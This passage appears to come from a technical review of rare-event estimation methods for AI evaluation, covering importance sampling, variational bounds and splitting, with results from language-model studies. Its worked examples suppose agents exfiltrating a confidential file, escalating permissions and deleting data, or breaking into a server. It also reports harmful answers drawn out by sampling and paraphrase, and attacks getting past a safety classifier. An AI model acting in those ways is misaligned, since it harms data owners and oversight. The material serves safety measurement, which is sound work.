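Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the average with an exact condition. The estimate converges to the right value exactly when, for nearly all successes the baseline would produce, the number of draws becomes large compared with the success's weight divided by p. They also show that seeing many successes in the sample isn't enough, as suggested by the two-tailed example, where half the draws succeed.

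For a normal tail, the best-fitting normal proposal has a divergence of about 0.42 nats however far out the threshold is, so the required number of draws doesn't grow with depth. That proposal is very narrow, and for distant thresholds the resulting estimate has infinite variance. Beh and colleagues conjecture that direct sampling may converge faster once there are enough draws for both methods to work, but taking that many draws is impractical for a deep event.

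Their formulas also give the number of draws needed when results have many dimensions and the evaluator shifts the proposal in the wrong direction. Suppose the event is that a result lies more than 6 standard deviations out in one particular direction. If the evaluator chooses the best centre along the direction of the shift, they need about 6 draws when the two directions agree, 670 when they differ by 30 degrees and 9 million when they differ by 60. At 90 degrees the best centre is the baseline's own, so the evaluator needs a billion draws, the same as when sampling from the baseline.

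### Long texts and agents

The probability of a language model's answer is a product of token probabilities, so the answer's weight is a product of ratios of token probabilities. Small differences at each token can therefore compound into very unequal weights, as Yang and colleagues note.

The divergences of the individual tokens add up in the same way. A divergence of 0.01 nats is about the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time. If the proposal differs from the conditioned baseline by this much at every token, the total over 10,000 tokens is 100 nats. The evaluator then needs about e¹⁰⁰, or 3 × 10⁴³, draws. If the differences at separate tokens are independent, the logarithm of the weight typically varies by about 14 nats, so the right figure might be nearer e⁸⁶ or e¹¹⁴, but this makes no practical difference. A hundred nats is 144 bits, so direct sampling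 would need fewer draws for any event less than 144 bits deep.

With a million draws, the proposal can diverge from the baseline by a total of about 14 nats, or 0.0014 nats per token if the divergence is spread evenly over 10,000 tokens. It is better to leave the model unchanged at most tokens and intervene only at the few that decide whether the event happens. Where the proposal and the baseline give a token the same probability, its ratio is 1 and it adds nothing to the variation in the weights.

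With an agent, the environment's unknown probabilities cancel out of the weight, as mentioned earlier, provided that the evaluator changes only how the agent chooses its actions. To see why, write the probability of a whole run as the product, over all steps, of

(the probability of the agent's action, given the history so far) × (the probability of the environment's response, given the history and the action).

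The second factor is the same under the baseline and the proposal at every step, so when we divide one product by the other, only the ratios of the action probabilities remain.

Suppose an agent tries to open a confidential file with probability 0.001 and, if the file server responds, emails the contents to an outsider with probability 0.002. The evaluator raises the probability of each choice to 0.5. A run with both choices has a weight of (0.001/0.5) × (0.002/0.5), or 8 × 10⁻⁶. If the server responds with an unknown probability s, a fraction s/4 of runs succeed on average, so the estimate averages (s/4) × 8 × 10⁻⁶, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ × s, which is the true probability.

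The cancellation fails if the evaluator also changes the environment, for example by making the server more reliable in the test than in normal use. An agent's written reasoning also counts among its actions, so if the proposal is a different model throughout, every token of that reasoning contributes a ratio, and a long run has the same problem as the 10,000-token text.

### Bounds from known solutions

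An evaluator who can calculate baseline probabilities can sometimes get a useful bound without sampling. Because p is the sum of the baseline probabilities of all the successes, it is at least f(x) for any success x, so the depth is at most −log₂ f(x). If the baseline is an open-weight model, the evaluator can calculate this bound using the AI's own result as x.

The limit can be far too high when there are many ways to succeed. In the exam example, a particular pattern of 15 right and 5 wrong answers has probability (1/4)¹⁵ × (3/4)⁵, which gives a limit of 32.1 bits, while the true depth of getting at least 15 right is 18.0 bits. Someone who knows several solutions can lower the limit by adding up their probabilities. But the language model from the previous section passed half the time although it wrote any particular program with a probability of only 2⁻⁶⁰, so finding its true depth this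 way would require a list of about 2⁵⁹ programs.

A *variational bound* uses a distribution over solutions instead of a list. Let q be any distribution that produces only successes. Then

log₂ p ≥ the average, over draws from q, of log₂ f(x) − log₂ q(x).

This follows from Jensen's inequality, because p is at least the average of f(x)/q(x) over draws from q. If q always produces the same solution, log₂ q(x) is zero and we get the single-solution bound. Spreading q over more solutions improves the bound if the baseline doesn't make the added ones much less likely. There are 15,504 patterns with exactly 15 right answers, all equally likely for a guesser. With q uniform over them, the bound falls by log₂ 15,504, or 13.9 bits, to 18.2 bits. It exceeds the true depth by only 0.15 bits because most guessers who get at least 15 right get exactly 15.

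The gap between the bound and the true value is the divergence from q to the conditioned baseline, so the bound is exact when q equals the conditioned baseline. Beh and colleagues prove a version of this result in which the baseline and the proposal swap roles.

An ordinary proposal also works if we use only its successful draws. The bound on log₂ p is then the average log₂ weight of those draws plus log₂ of the success rate. For P(Z > 6) and the normal centred at 6, this gives a depth of at most 33.9 bits, compared with the true 29.9. The bound is looser than the importance sampling estimate, but an average of logarithms is much less sensitive to a few enormous weights, so it can be estimated reliably with far fewer draws when the weights have collapsed.

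All these bounds are lower bounds on p, so they limit how far into the tail an achievement can lie, or show that a dangerous behaviour has at least a certain probability. The importance sampling estimate is itself a bound of this kind with high probability, because an unbiased estimate seldom greatly exceeds the true value. Weighted successes cannot show that a behaviour is rarer than some figure, because the proposal could always have missed a region that holds more probability. To show that a behaviour is rare, the evaluator needs draws from the baseline itself, and the 3/n rule limits how rare those draws can show it to be.

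### The chance of drawing a trained network

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) gives the most extreme estimate of this kind. The paper estimates the probability that random weights, drawn as they would be before training, give a network that behaves like the trained Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters. Behaving like it means that the network's predictions are within an average divergence of 0.01 nats from the trained model's. The estimated probability is one in 10^(360 million), a depth of about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 bits per parameter.

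The basic method starts from the trained weights, picks a random direction, and finds how far the weights can move that way before the behaviour changes too much. Repeating this in many directions maps out the region of similar networks. If all weights are equally likely, the region's probability is proportional to the average of these distances after each is raised to the power of the number of parameters. The estimate is unbiased, but Scherlis and Belrose say it is, "with high probability, millions of orders of magnitude too small".

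The reason is that each distance is raised to the power of 31 million. A direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes about 10^134,000 times as much to the average, so the estimate is practically equal to its largest term. The long directions that determine the true average are far too rare to turn up in a sample of a thousand. Scherlis and Belrose give a simplified model in which the region is a stretched ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid were ten times as long along half of its axes as along the other half, nearly every random direction would give about the same distance, and the estimate would be too small by about 11 million orders of magnitude. More samples would hardly help, because nearly all of them would be too low by a similar amount.

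Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error with importance sampling. They favoured directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, and weighted the samples to correct for this. To identify those directions, they used the running record of each parameter's squared gradients kept by Adam, the algorithm that trained the network. The new estimates were larger than nearly all of the old ones. An unbiased estimate is very unlikely to be too high by many orders of magnitude, so they could treat the larger estimate as the more accurate one. Anyone choosing among several proposal distributions can use the same rule when the true value can't be checked.

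Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that it is unclear how close the improved estimate is. It covers only networks that can be reached from the trained one in a straight line without the behaviour changing on the way. This leaves out copies of the network with the hidden units in a different order, which have different weights but behave identically. The 1.2 billion bits are therefore an upper limit on the depth of the behaviour, and nobody knows how far below it the true depth lies. The estimates may be more useful for comparing networks. As Scherlis and Belrose had predicted, the estimated region was smaller for an image classifier deliberately trained to generalise badly than for a normally trained one.

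## Importance sampling applied to language models

A language model can show a behaviour once in a million answers, a depth of 19.9 bits, for two reasons. One input in a million may trigger it every time, in which case ordinary users will hardly ever see it, but anyone who finds such an input can repeat the behaviour at will. Or every input may trigger it in one answer out of a million, so that anyone who asks the same question often enough will eventually see it.

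Some researchers use importance sampling to estimate how often a language model's output has a given property when inputs are drawn at random. Others keep one query fixed and estimate its *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single sampled answer shows a given behaviour.

### Random inputs

Wu and Hilton's founding study for language models used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. The models always output the token with the highest *logit*, the raw score a model gives each possible next token, so all the randomness was in the input. Wu and Hilton drew the tokens of each input independently, using eight distributions that included random hexadecimal characters, Spanish word fragments and tokens common in Python code. For almost every combination of model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens. The targets had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each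 method could run the model up to 65,536 times.

Two of their methods are importance samplers. *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* adjusts the token probabilities at each input position separately. The gradient of the target's logit approximates how much the logit would change with a different token at a given position. The method averages these effects over a batch of inputs, multiplies each token's baseline probability by e^(effect/T), and rescales the results to sum to 1 at each position. The temperature T controls how strongly the proposal favours tokens that raise the logit. The effects depend on which inputs the method averages over, so it works in rounds. In each of 256 rounds, it draws 256 inputs from the current proposal and uses them both to estimate the target's probability and to update the effects. The final estimate is the average over all rounds.

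This proposal can't capture combinations of tokens. For example, if a model outputs the target only when the last two input tokens are the same, no position matters much on its own. *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* instead favours whole inputs with a high target logit, by multiplying each input's baseline probability by e^(logit/T). It can't sample from this distribution directly, because rescaling the weights to sum to 1 would require a sum over all possible inputs. The method therefore takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks a position at random, uses the gradient to suggest a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule ensures that, in the long run, the walk visits inputs in proportion to their proposal probabilities. The method runs 32 walks at once and discards the first third of each, because the early steps still depend on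 where the walk started. Counting those steps, it used 1.5 times the budgeted number of model runs.

The other two methods record the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from it, without searching for an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton call this *activation extrapolation*. The simpler method, *Gaussian Logit Difference*, takes the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit on each input, fits a normal distribution to these gaps, and calculates the chance that the gap closes.

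*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* records the model's activations just before the output layer on 65,536 inputs. It splits each set into two uncorrelated parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing everything else. If the parts are also independent, any first part can be paired with any second part, which gives 4.3 billion synthetic combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would make the model output the target. When both parts contribute equally to an event of probability p, the number of inputs needed falls from about 1/p to 1/√p. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, that means about 32,000 inputs instead of a billion. The method has no advantage over direct sampling when one part alone decides the outcome.

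The table gives each method's typical (root-mean-square) error in bits, calculated from the squared errors that Wu and Hilton report.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every target | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
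| Metropolis–Hastings | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Importance sampling did best, but the improvement was modest. All the targets lie within a range of 13.3 bits, so a single well-chosen guess is within about four bits of most of them. The best method for the four-layer model reduces the typical error to 2.4 bits, a factor of five in probability. An evaluator could expect a larger error in practice, because Wu and Hilton first corrected each method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets, which is impossible without knowing some true probabilities.

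The independent method got worse as the models grew, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens. Which method was more accurate also depended on the type of input. On inputs in which each letter introduces a word that begins with it, the four-layer model's typical error was 1.5 bits with Metropolis–Hastings and 3.1 with the independent method. On Spanish fragments, the independent method did better, with a typical error of 2.7 bits compared with 3.2 for Metropolis–Hastings.

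Quadratic Logit Decomposition improved with more samples but levelled off at a lower accuracy than the importance samplers, so its two parts can't be fully independent. Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that don't need to find successes. They give the example of a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate that hash's probability as zero. But treating the hash as random immediately gives a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

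Wu and Hilton could check their estimates down to about 30 bits, but only for very simple events. They point out that a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out, and that the behaviours of real concern probably involve long answers or actions in the outside world.

### Failures on school maths problems

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, also drew inputs at random but looked at whole answers. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or a failure probability of 10⁻⁵. They replaced the names and numbers in nine school maths problems with blanks, then filled the blanks in different ways to generate about 100,000 versions of each. The baseline is a random draw from these versions. To reduce random slips, they asked the model each question several times and counted a failure if the most common answer was wrong.

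The failures clustered around particular values. On a problem about how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when the blue fraction was 2/7. In one version, it calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On another problem, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came when an area was 35, because it repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

This clustering lets Kim and colleagues learn a proposal by the *cross-entropy method*. The proposal starts the same as the baseline. In each round, they draw a batch of versions from it and keep those that the model gets wrong. They weight each failure by its importance weight to estimate each value's share of failures under the baseline, then move the proposal's probabilities a tenth of the way towards these shares. After ten rounds, they mix some of the baseline back in and use the result for ordinary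 importance sampling. The model's answer probabilities cancel out of the weights, so the method also works for the closed Gemini model.

Kim and colleagues measured the gain as the reduction in the number of draws needed for a confidence interval of the same width. The largest gain was 156-fold, for the Gemini model on the area problem. With the most votes per question and a proposal containing 10% baseline, the other 16 model-problem combinations had gains between 1 and 17. Most gains are small because favoring the values that often lead to failure makes failures only a few times as frequent. For example, if 80% of failures share one of a blank's ten equally likely values, always choosing that value makes failures only eight times as frequent, and the proposal still has to cover the other 20% of failures. Each reported gain is also the best from several batch sizes, so an evaluator who has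 to choose one in advance may save fewer draws.

More votes generally increased the gain, because voting removes random slips and leaves the questions that the model consistently gets wrong. For the Gemini model on the area problem, the gain rose from almost nothing with four votes to 156-fold with sixteen. But voting also changes the event being measured, because it excludes the random slips that a user who asks only once would also face.

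The method updates its proposal only when a batch contains failures. Even with the largest batches, of 100,000 draws, the ten rounds total only a million draws, so the method can't begin to improve the proposal for failures much rarer than one in a million.

The lowest failure rate that Kim and colleagues highlight is 0.0254%, or 11.9 bits, for gpt-oss-20b on one of the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.0614% of the time on the same problem, so the estimates can distinguish two models that both look perfect on an ordinary test. Where a model never failed, Kim and colleagues report an upper bound on the failure rate of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, or at least 17.5 bits. That bound implies reliability above 99.999%, but it comes from counting zero failures, and importance sampling does not improve it.

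To check their estimates, they simulated a billion direct draws from a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per version. This tests the sampling method precisely, but it can't detect kinds of failure that never occurred in the pool.

### Sampled answers to one query

Angell and colleagues held the query fixed. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse, and added no text to get round the refusal. For each request, they compared a single answer from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, with 10,000 sampled answers. The *grader*, which is the program, model or person that decides whether a result counts as a success, was a small language model trained to recognise harmful answers.

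| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, greedy decoding | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a query even if only one answer in 10,000 was harmful, and some of those single answers may have been graded wrongly, as a later section discusses. Still, a test with one answer per query gives little information about the tail, and it can rank models in the wrong order. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at small sample counts, but to more queries beyond about 1,000 samples per query.

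For importance sampling, Angell and colleagues used a modified copy of the model as the proposal. The copy gives harmful answers more often but otherwise stays close to the original. They chose its settings on a tenth of the queries, using the same cross-entropy criterion as Kim and colleagues, and then applied it to all the queries. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability around 10⁻⁴. They also tested the method on harmless but leading questions, estimating how often two models flattered the user or invented facts. The advantage over direct sampling was larger for the rarer behaviour.

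Angell and colleagues checked these estimates against 10,000 direct samples per query, which can't measure anything rarer than about 10⁻⁴, or 13.3 bits. Direct sampling is imprecise even at that limit, since a single harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with any probability from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, a range of nearly eight bits. They also left out queries for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, which biases the comparison. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵, about nine queries in ten drop out, and the direct estimate for the rest is at least ten times too high. An accurate importance sampling estimate would then look too low, and errors on the omitted queries would go unnoticed.

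Some of their published estimates are far outside the range this check covers. For one query to Phi-4, the estimated probability is 5.0 × 10⁻¹², or 37.5 bits. The estimate is unbiased, so the true depth is unlikely to be much more than 37.5 bits, but it could easily be much less if the proposal missed the harmful answers that the original model is most likely to give.

The estimate for the same query depends heavily on its wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, and the most harmful paraphrase of this one had an estimated probability of 1.5 × 10⁻³, a depth of only 9.4 bits. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was zero for the original wording and 0.14 for one paraphrase.

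Direct sampling supports the high estimates. In 100 tries at each of 100 queries, Llama-3.1-8B produced a harmful answer to 11% of the queries in their original wording, but to 61% in the worst paraphrase. An elicitation probability therefore applies only to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues also use such estimates to forecast the risk from queries they haven't tested, which the section on extreme value theory covers.

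### Checking estimates at 30 bits

Yang and colleagues wanted events much rarer than 10⁻⁴ whose probabilities they could still verify. In most of their 319 events, a particular token appears somewhere in the 10, 30 or 50 tokens that the model writes after a fixed prompt. They used GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion.

For events of this type, the model's token probabilities provide a much better reference than counting. At every step, the model calculates the probability of every token in its vocabulary. If the target hasn't appeared yet, its probability at that step is the chance that it first appears there. Adding up these chances along an ordinary text gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. Every text contributes a positive amount, even if none of them contains the target. With about a million texts, the reference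 error was 1.3% for the rarest target, which had a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ (29.8 bits). Counting appearances would take about 100 billion texts to reach an error of 10%.

The shortcut works less well for other events. When the event required three particular words, it helped only in texts where two had already appeared. The smallest reference probability for these events is 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ (19.6 bits), with an error of 7%. For texts that a classifier rates as profane, Yang and colleagues had to count how often they occurred in samples, and the rarest event they checked had a depth of 14 bits.

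Their method, *Iterative Unalignment*, also uses a modified copy of the model as the proposal, but trains a separate copy for each event. The training doesn't need examples of the event. It relies on a smoother signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. For a single token, this signal is the probability the model gives that token at each step.

Yang and colleagues measured how many samples each method needed for 95 out of 100 estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth, or 3.3 bits. For tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts by GPT-2, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples and direct sampling needed 92 million. The direct sampling figure is about 3/p, in line with the 3/n rule. One estimate took about 37 minutes of computing with Iterative Unalignment, including training, and about 25 days with direct sampling. With 128 samples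 after training, 95% of estimates for GPT-2 events rarer than 10⁻⁷ fell within a factor of about 15 of the truth on average, or 3.9 bits.

Training wastes compute on more common events. For a three-word sequence with a probability of 0.26%, estimation with training took 59 times as much compute as direct sampling. Among the three-word sequences tested, training reduced the total compute at a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵ but not at 10⁻⁴.

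### Successes that the proposal misses

Yang and colleagues call it *under-coverage* when a proposal gives some successes too little probability compared with the baseline. Most estimates are then too low, and the problem may not show in the observed weights (see the previous section).

Their training has to make the event more frequent while still covering all the ways it can happen, so they penalize the proposal for departing from the original model. When they set this penalty too low, the proposal concentrated on a few kinds of text and the estimates were far too small. When they set it too high, the event remained rare. They therefore use the effective sample size to adjust the penalty during training.

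Events that can happen in more ways were harder to cover. For three words in a fixed order, with a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, the method needed 1,152 samples to get within a factor of ten. For the same three words in any order, it needed 4,096, although the event was three times as likely.

The cross-entropy method did poorly on these long sequences of choices. In one trial with importance weights, the learned proposal produced a fairly common token only 1.6 times as often as the original model. When Yang and colleagues dropped the weights and trained directly on the most promising texts, the proposal concentrated on those texts and the resulting probability estimate was far too low. Kim and colleagues' problem was easier because they had only a few blanks to adjust and failures already appeared in ordinary batches.

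Yang and colleagues also tested a method by Dorman and colleagues (2026), which repeatedly cuts a text at a random point, writes a new ending, and favours texts with a higher score. On five tokens with depths from 10.7 to 26.0 bits, Iterative Unalignment came within 0.7 bits every time. Dorman's method did equally well on the two most common tokens but returned zero for the other three, despite a larger computing budget. It was run with the same settings for every token, so tuning might improve it.

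Single tokens are a favourable case for Iterative Unalignment because the training signal is closely tied to the event. To test cases where the tie is weaker, Yang and colleagues trained a proposal to produce the word "connect" and used it to estimate the probabilities of other events. The error grew when the event also accepted other words, because the proposal had not been trained to produce texts with those words but without "connect". The error also grew when the event required other words in addition to "connect".

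They argue that without an exact signal, aiming too broadly is safer than aiming too narrowly. Suppose the event is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data. Every such run includes a delete command, so a proposal that makes delete commands more frequent can reach all of them, though the agent will lack permission in many of the sampled runs. Aiming at one particular way of gaining permission would waste fewer runs, but the estimate could leave out every run in which the agent gains permission another way.

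## Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Splitting draws every random step from the baseline itself and repeatedly copies the runs that have come closest to the event. Unlike importance sampling, it doesn't require the evaluator to find a proposal that covers the successes.

In the 20-question exam, anyone who gets 15 or more answers right also gets at least 8 right, at least 10, and so on. So the chance that a guesser gets 15 or more is the chance of getting 8 or more, times the share of those guessers who get 10 or more, and so on down the table.

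| Right answers, at least | Chance for a guesser | Share of those at the previous level | Bits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.0139 | 0.136 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.067 | 3.9 |
| 13 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.196 | 2.3 |
| 14 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.161 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.129 | 3.0 |

Each step has a probability between 1 in 15 and 1 in 5, so a thousand guessers are enough to estimate it roughly. Multiplying the shares gives the tail probability, and adding up their bits gives the 18.0 bits from earlier.

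In general, let S be the score and choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₘ, where Lₘ is the score of the achievement. Then

p = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ given S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ Lₘ given S ≥ Lₘ₋₁).

This holds exactly for any baseline, and the steps don't have to be independent. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) dates both splitting and importance sampling to the 1950s. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) traces splitting to early studies of particle transmission and of the shapes of polymer molecules.

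### From one level to the next

To estimate each later step, we need many runs that have already reached the previous level. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (López, 2026) describes the simplest algorithm, which fixes the levels in advance.

1. Start M runs from the baseline.
2. Count the share that reach the first level.
3. Discard the rest, and copy randomly chosen survivors until there are M runs again.
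4. Give each copy fresh randomness, and count the share that reach the next level.
5. Repeat up to the last level and multiply the shares together.

There are two ways to give the copies fresh randomness. If a run unfolds over time, like an agent's work on a task, the evaluator saves the run's state when it first reaches a level and continues each copy from there.

If the result is a finished object, the evaluator can *perturb* it instead. For example, the evaluator can start with an exam paper that has at least 8 right answers, pick a few questions at random and guess them again. The evaluator keeps the new paper if it still has at least 8 right answers, and otherwise goes back to the old one. After enough of these moves, papers with at least 8 right answers appear in the same proportions as guessers produce them. For most other baselines, the rule for accepting a change must also compare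 the baseline probabilities of the old and new results, as in Wu and Hilton's random walk through inputs.

An evaluator rarely knows in advance where to put the levels. *Adaptive* versions rank the runs by a progress measure and set the next level at the score that, say, the top tenth reach, which fixes the share for that step at 0.1. Once at least a tenth of the runs reach the target, the algorithm stops and uses the share that reached it as the last factor.

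According to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015), adaptive versions appeared in several fields in the 2000s under the names adaptive multilevel splitting, *subset simulation* and nested sampling. Engineers use the name subset simulation, usually for the version that perturbs finished results. Cérou and Guyader prove that, with many runs, an adaptive version is as precise as one with fixed levels placed optimally.

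*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) studies a version for runs that unfold over time. Each round discards only the runs whose best score so far is lowest and replaces each with a copy of a better run. The copy matches the better run up to the moment that run passed the discarded score, then continues with fresh randomness. The paper proves that the estimate is unbiased for any number of runs and any progress measure, as long as the program handles ties correctly.

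### Nine steps of one in ten

Suppose an event has a probability of 10⁻⁹, or 29.9 bits, and nine levels divide it into steps of one in ten. With 1,000 runs per level, about 100 survive each time. A standard approximation, which López uses, gives the relative variance of the estimate as the sum over all levels of

(1 − pₖ)/(pₖM),

where pₖ is the probability of step k. Each level contributes 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009, and nine levels contribute 0.081. The relative error is the square root of this, about 28%, so the depth is uncertain by only 0.4 bits. The whole estimate takes 9,000 runs. Direct sampling would need about 12 billion for the same error.

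An event twice as deep, at 10⁻¹⁸, would take 18 levels. Because twice as many levels would contribute errors, each would need 2,000 runs to keep the total error at 28%, or 36,000 runs altogether. The number of runs therefore grows with the square of the depth instead of doubling with every additional bit.

For a given number of levels, steps of equal probability give the smallest error. With a fixed total number of runs, the formula gives the lowest variance for steps of about one in five, but the choice isn't critical. Steps of one in ten raise the variance by 10% and steps of one half by 35%. Steps of one in a hundred triple it and increase the risk of *extinction*, in which no run reaches the next level and the estimate is zero.

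These figures are idealized, because the formula leaves out the dependence between levels that copying creates and assumes that all survivors at a level are equally likely to reach the next one.

### Misleading progress

The exam shows how an obvious progress measure, the number of right answers so far, can fail. Suppose guessers answer the questions in order and we copy their unfinished papers as soon as they have 8 right answers. About 102 of 1,000 guessers get that far, but only about six do so by question 13, early enough to still reach 15. The other 96 cannot reach 15 and neither can their copies, so about 94% of the next round is wasted. Perturbing finished papers avoids this problem, because a new guess can correct any wrong answer.

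The best possible measure of progress is the chance of success from the current state. For a guesser with 8 right answers, this chance is 0.35% after question 10, 0.04% after question 12 and zero after question 14. If we could calculate it for every state, we wouldn't need splitting. In practice, the measure only has to separate runs with good prospects from runs with poor ones.

With a poor progress measure, the estimate can be unbiased and still come out too low nearly every time, for the same reason as in importance sampling. Bréhier and colleagues link this "apparent bias" to experiments in which two measures gave confidence intervals that didn't overlap. They recommend comparing estimates from different measures, which all have the same average. If the estimates disagree, the higher one is usually more trustworthy, as with competing proposals.

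For agents, evaluators often write the progress measure by hand as a list of milestones, which the next section covers. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes hand-made measures as the bottleneck of subset simulation and learns one from data instead. It maps labelled failures and non-failures to points in a model's internal representation, then scores new inputs by how close they lie to the failures.

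They tested this on attempts to get harmful answers past a model's safeguards, using the representations of the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B. When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The measure that worked best on images of handwritten digits did worse here. The method also needs labelled examples of the failure to build the measure and to correct its estimates, and there may be none for a very rare behaviour.

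A progress measure can also miss a route to success. Suppose an agent must choose at the start of a run between two ways into a server. It can find nine passwords in sequence, each with a one in ten chance, or build a tool that opens everything at once. It chooses the tool in one run in 1,000, and finishes it in one in 1,000 of those. The tool then accounts for nearly all of the event's probability, which is about 10⁻⁶, or 19.9 bits.

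If the progress measure counts passwords, the runs that build the tool show no progress until the end. With 1,000 runs per level, the chance that any of the initial runs finishes the tool is one in 1,000. Almost every estimate will be near 10⁻⁹, which is ten bits too deep. The output will look normal because about a hundred runs will survive each level.

### Copies that stay too similar

After many rounds of copying, the surviving runs may descend from only a few of the original ones. In the nine-level example, even with an ideal progress measure, the hundred or so final successes descend from only about 19 of the original 1,000 runs. With a poor measure, they can all descend from a single lucky run. They then share its early steps, such as the opening of an answer or an agent's initial plan, and provide little more evidence than one success would.

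Perturbation can fix this, because enough random changes make a copy nearly independent of its ancestor. Subedi and colleagues therefore perturb their simulated weather after each round of copying. But the changes have to be the right size. If an exam paper must keep at least 14 right answers, guessing all 20 questions again succeeds only three times in 100,000, so almost every copy stays unchanged. Guessing one question again succeeds about half the time but changes very little, so producing a different paper takes many changes. If no change ever succeeded, the population would contain only results from the original sample, and the method would amount to direct sampling.

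Continuing copies of a run fails in a similar way when little randomness remains. Copies of an almost finished answer will end the same way, and a model that always picks the most probable token will continue every copy identically.

Scores with flat stretches, where many runs tie, can also bias the estimate. Suppose an adaptive algorithm aims to keep the top 100 of 1,000 runs, but 40 score above the cut-off and 300 tie at it. The share at or above the cut-off is 0.34. If the program keeps all the tied runs but still records the planned share of 0.1, it underestimates the probability by a factor of 3.4 and overstates the depth by 1.8 bits. Recording the actual share fixes this error.

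A long flat stretch in the score is harder to deal with. If a coding agent's score stays at zero until its program runs, the ranking provides no guidance before then, so the first level above zero is as hard to reach as with direct sampling.

### Continuing unfinished answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a form of splitting that researchers first used to simulate how proteins bind. Weighted Ensemble gives each unfinished answer a weight. At regular checkpoints, it sorts the answers into groups and gives each group roughly the same number of copies.

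Suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01 and two of them look promising. The method replaces these two with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0004, and reduces the other 98 to 50 answers, each with a weight of 0.0196, so the total weight of each group stays the same. When all the answers are finished, the estimate is the total weight of those that count as successes.

This method is unbiased for any grouping. If an answer has weight w in a group with total weight W, and the group gets n copies, the answer gets nw/W copies on average. Each copy has weight W/n, so the answer's expected total weight is still w. The method also keeps some answers from every group, including groups that start slowly.

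But a poor grouping can make the method worse than direct sampling. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a 33-million-parameter model continued children's stories with toxic text. For one prompt, they estimated a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, or 16.3 bits, from about a million direct samples. Each Weighted Ensemble estimate used 14,336 samples.

| How the method grouped the unfinished stories | Efficiency compared with direct sampling |
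|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 |
| By the toxicity of the text so far | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal activations at first, then by toxicity | 1.0 to 2.2 |

Grouping by toxicity did badly because it is hard to tell from the opening of a story whether it will turn toxic. The model's activations contain more information about what is coming, so Liu and colleagues used them up to the eighth checkpoint. Even the best grouping only doubled the efficiency. A single estimate still had a typical error of about 160%, compared with the roughly 12% that ideal splitting into five steps would have given with the same number of runs.

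The estimates with activation-based grouping, averaged over 40 runs, came within 5% of the reference. The data are too uncertain to confirm agreement that close, because the reference is based on only about 13 toxic stories and is uncertain by 28%, and the average of the 40 runs is uncertain by roughly as much.

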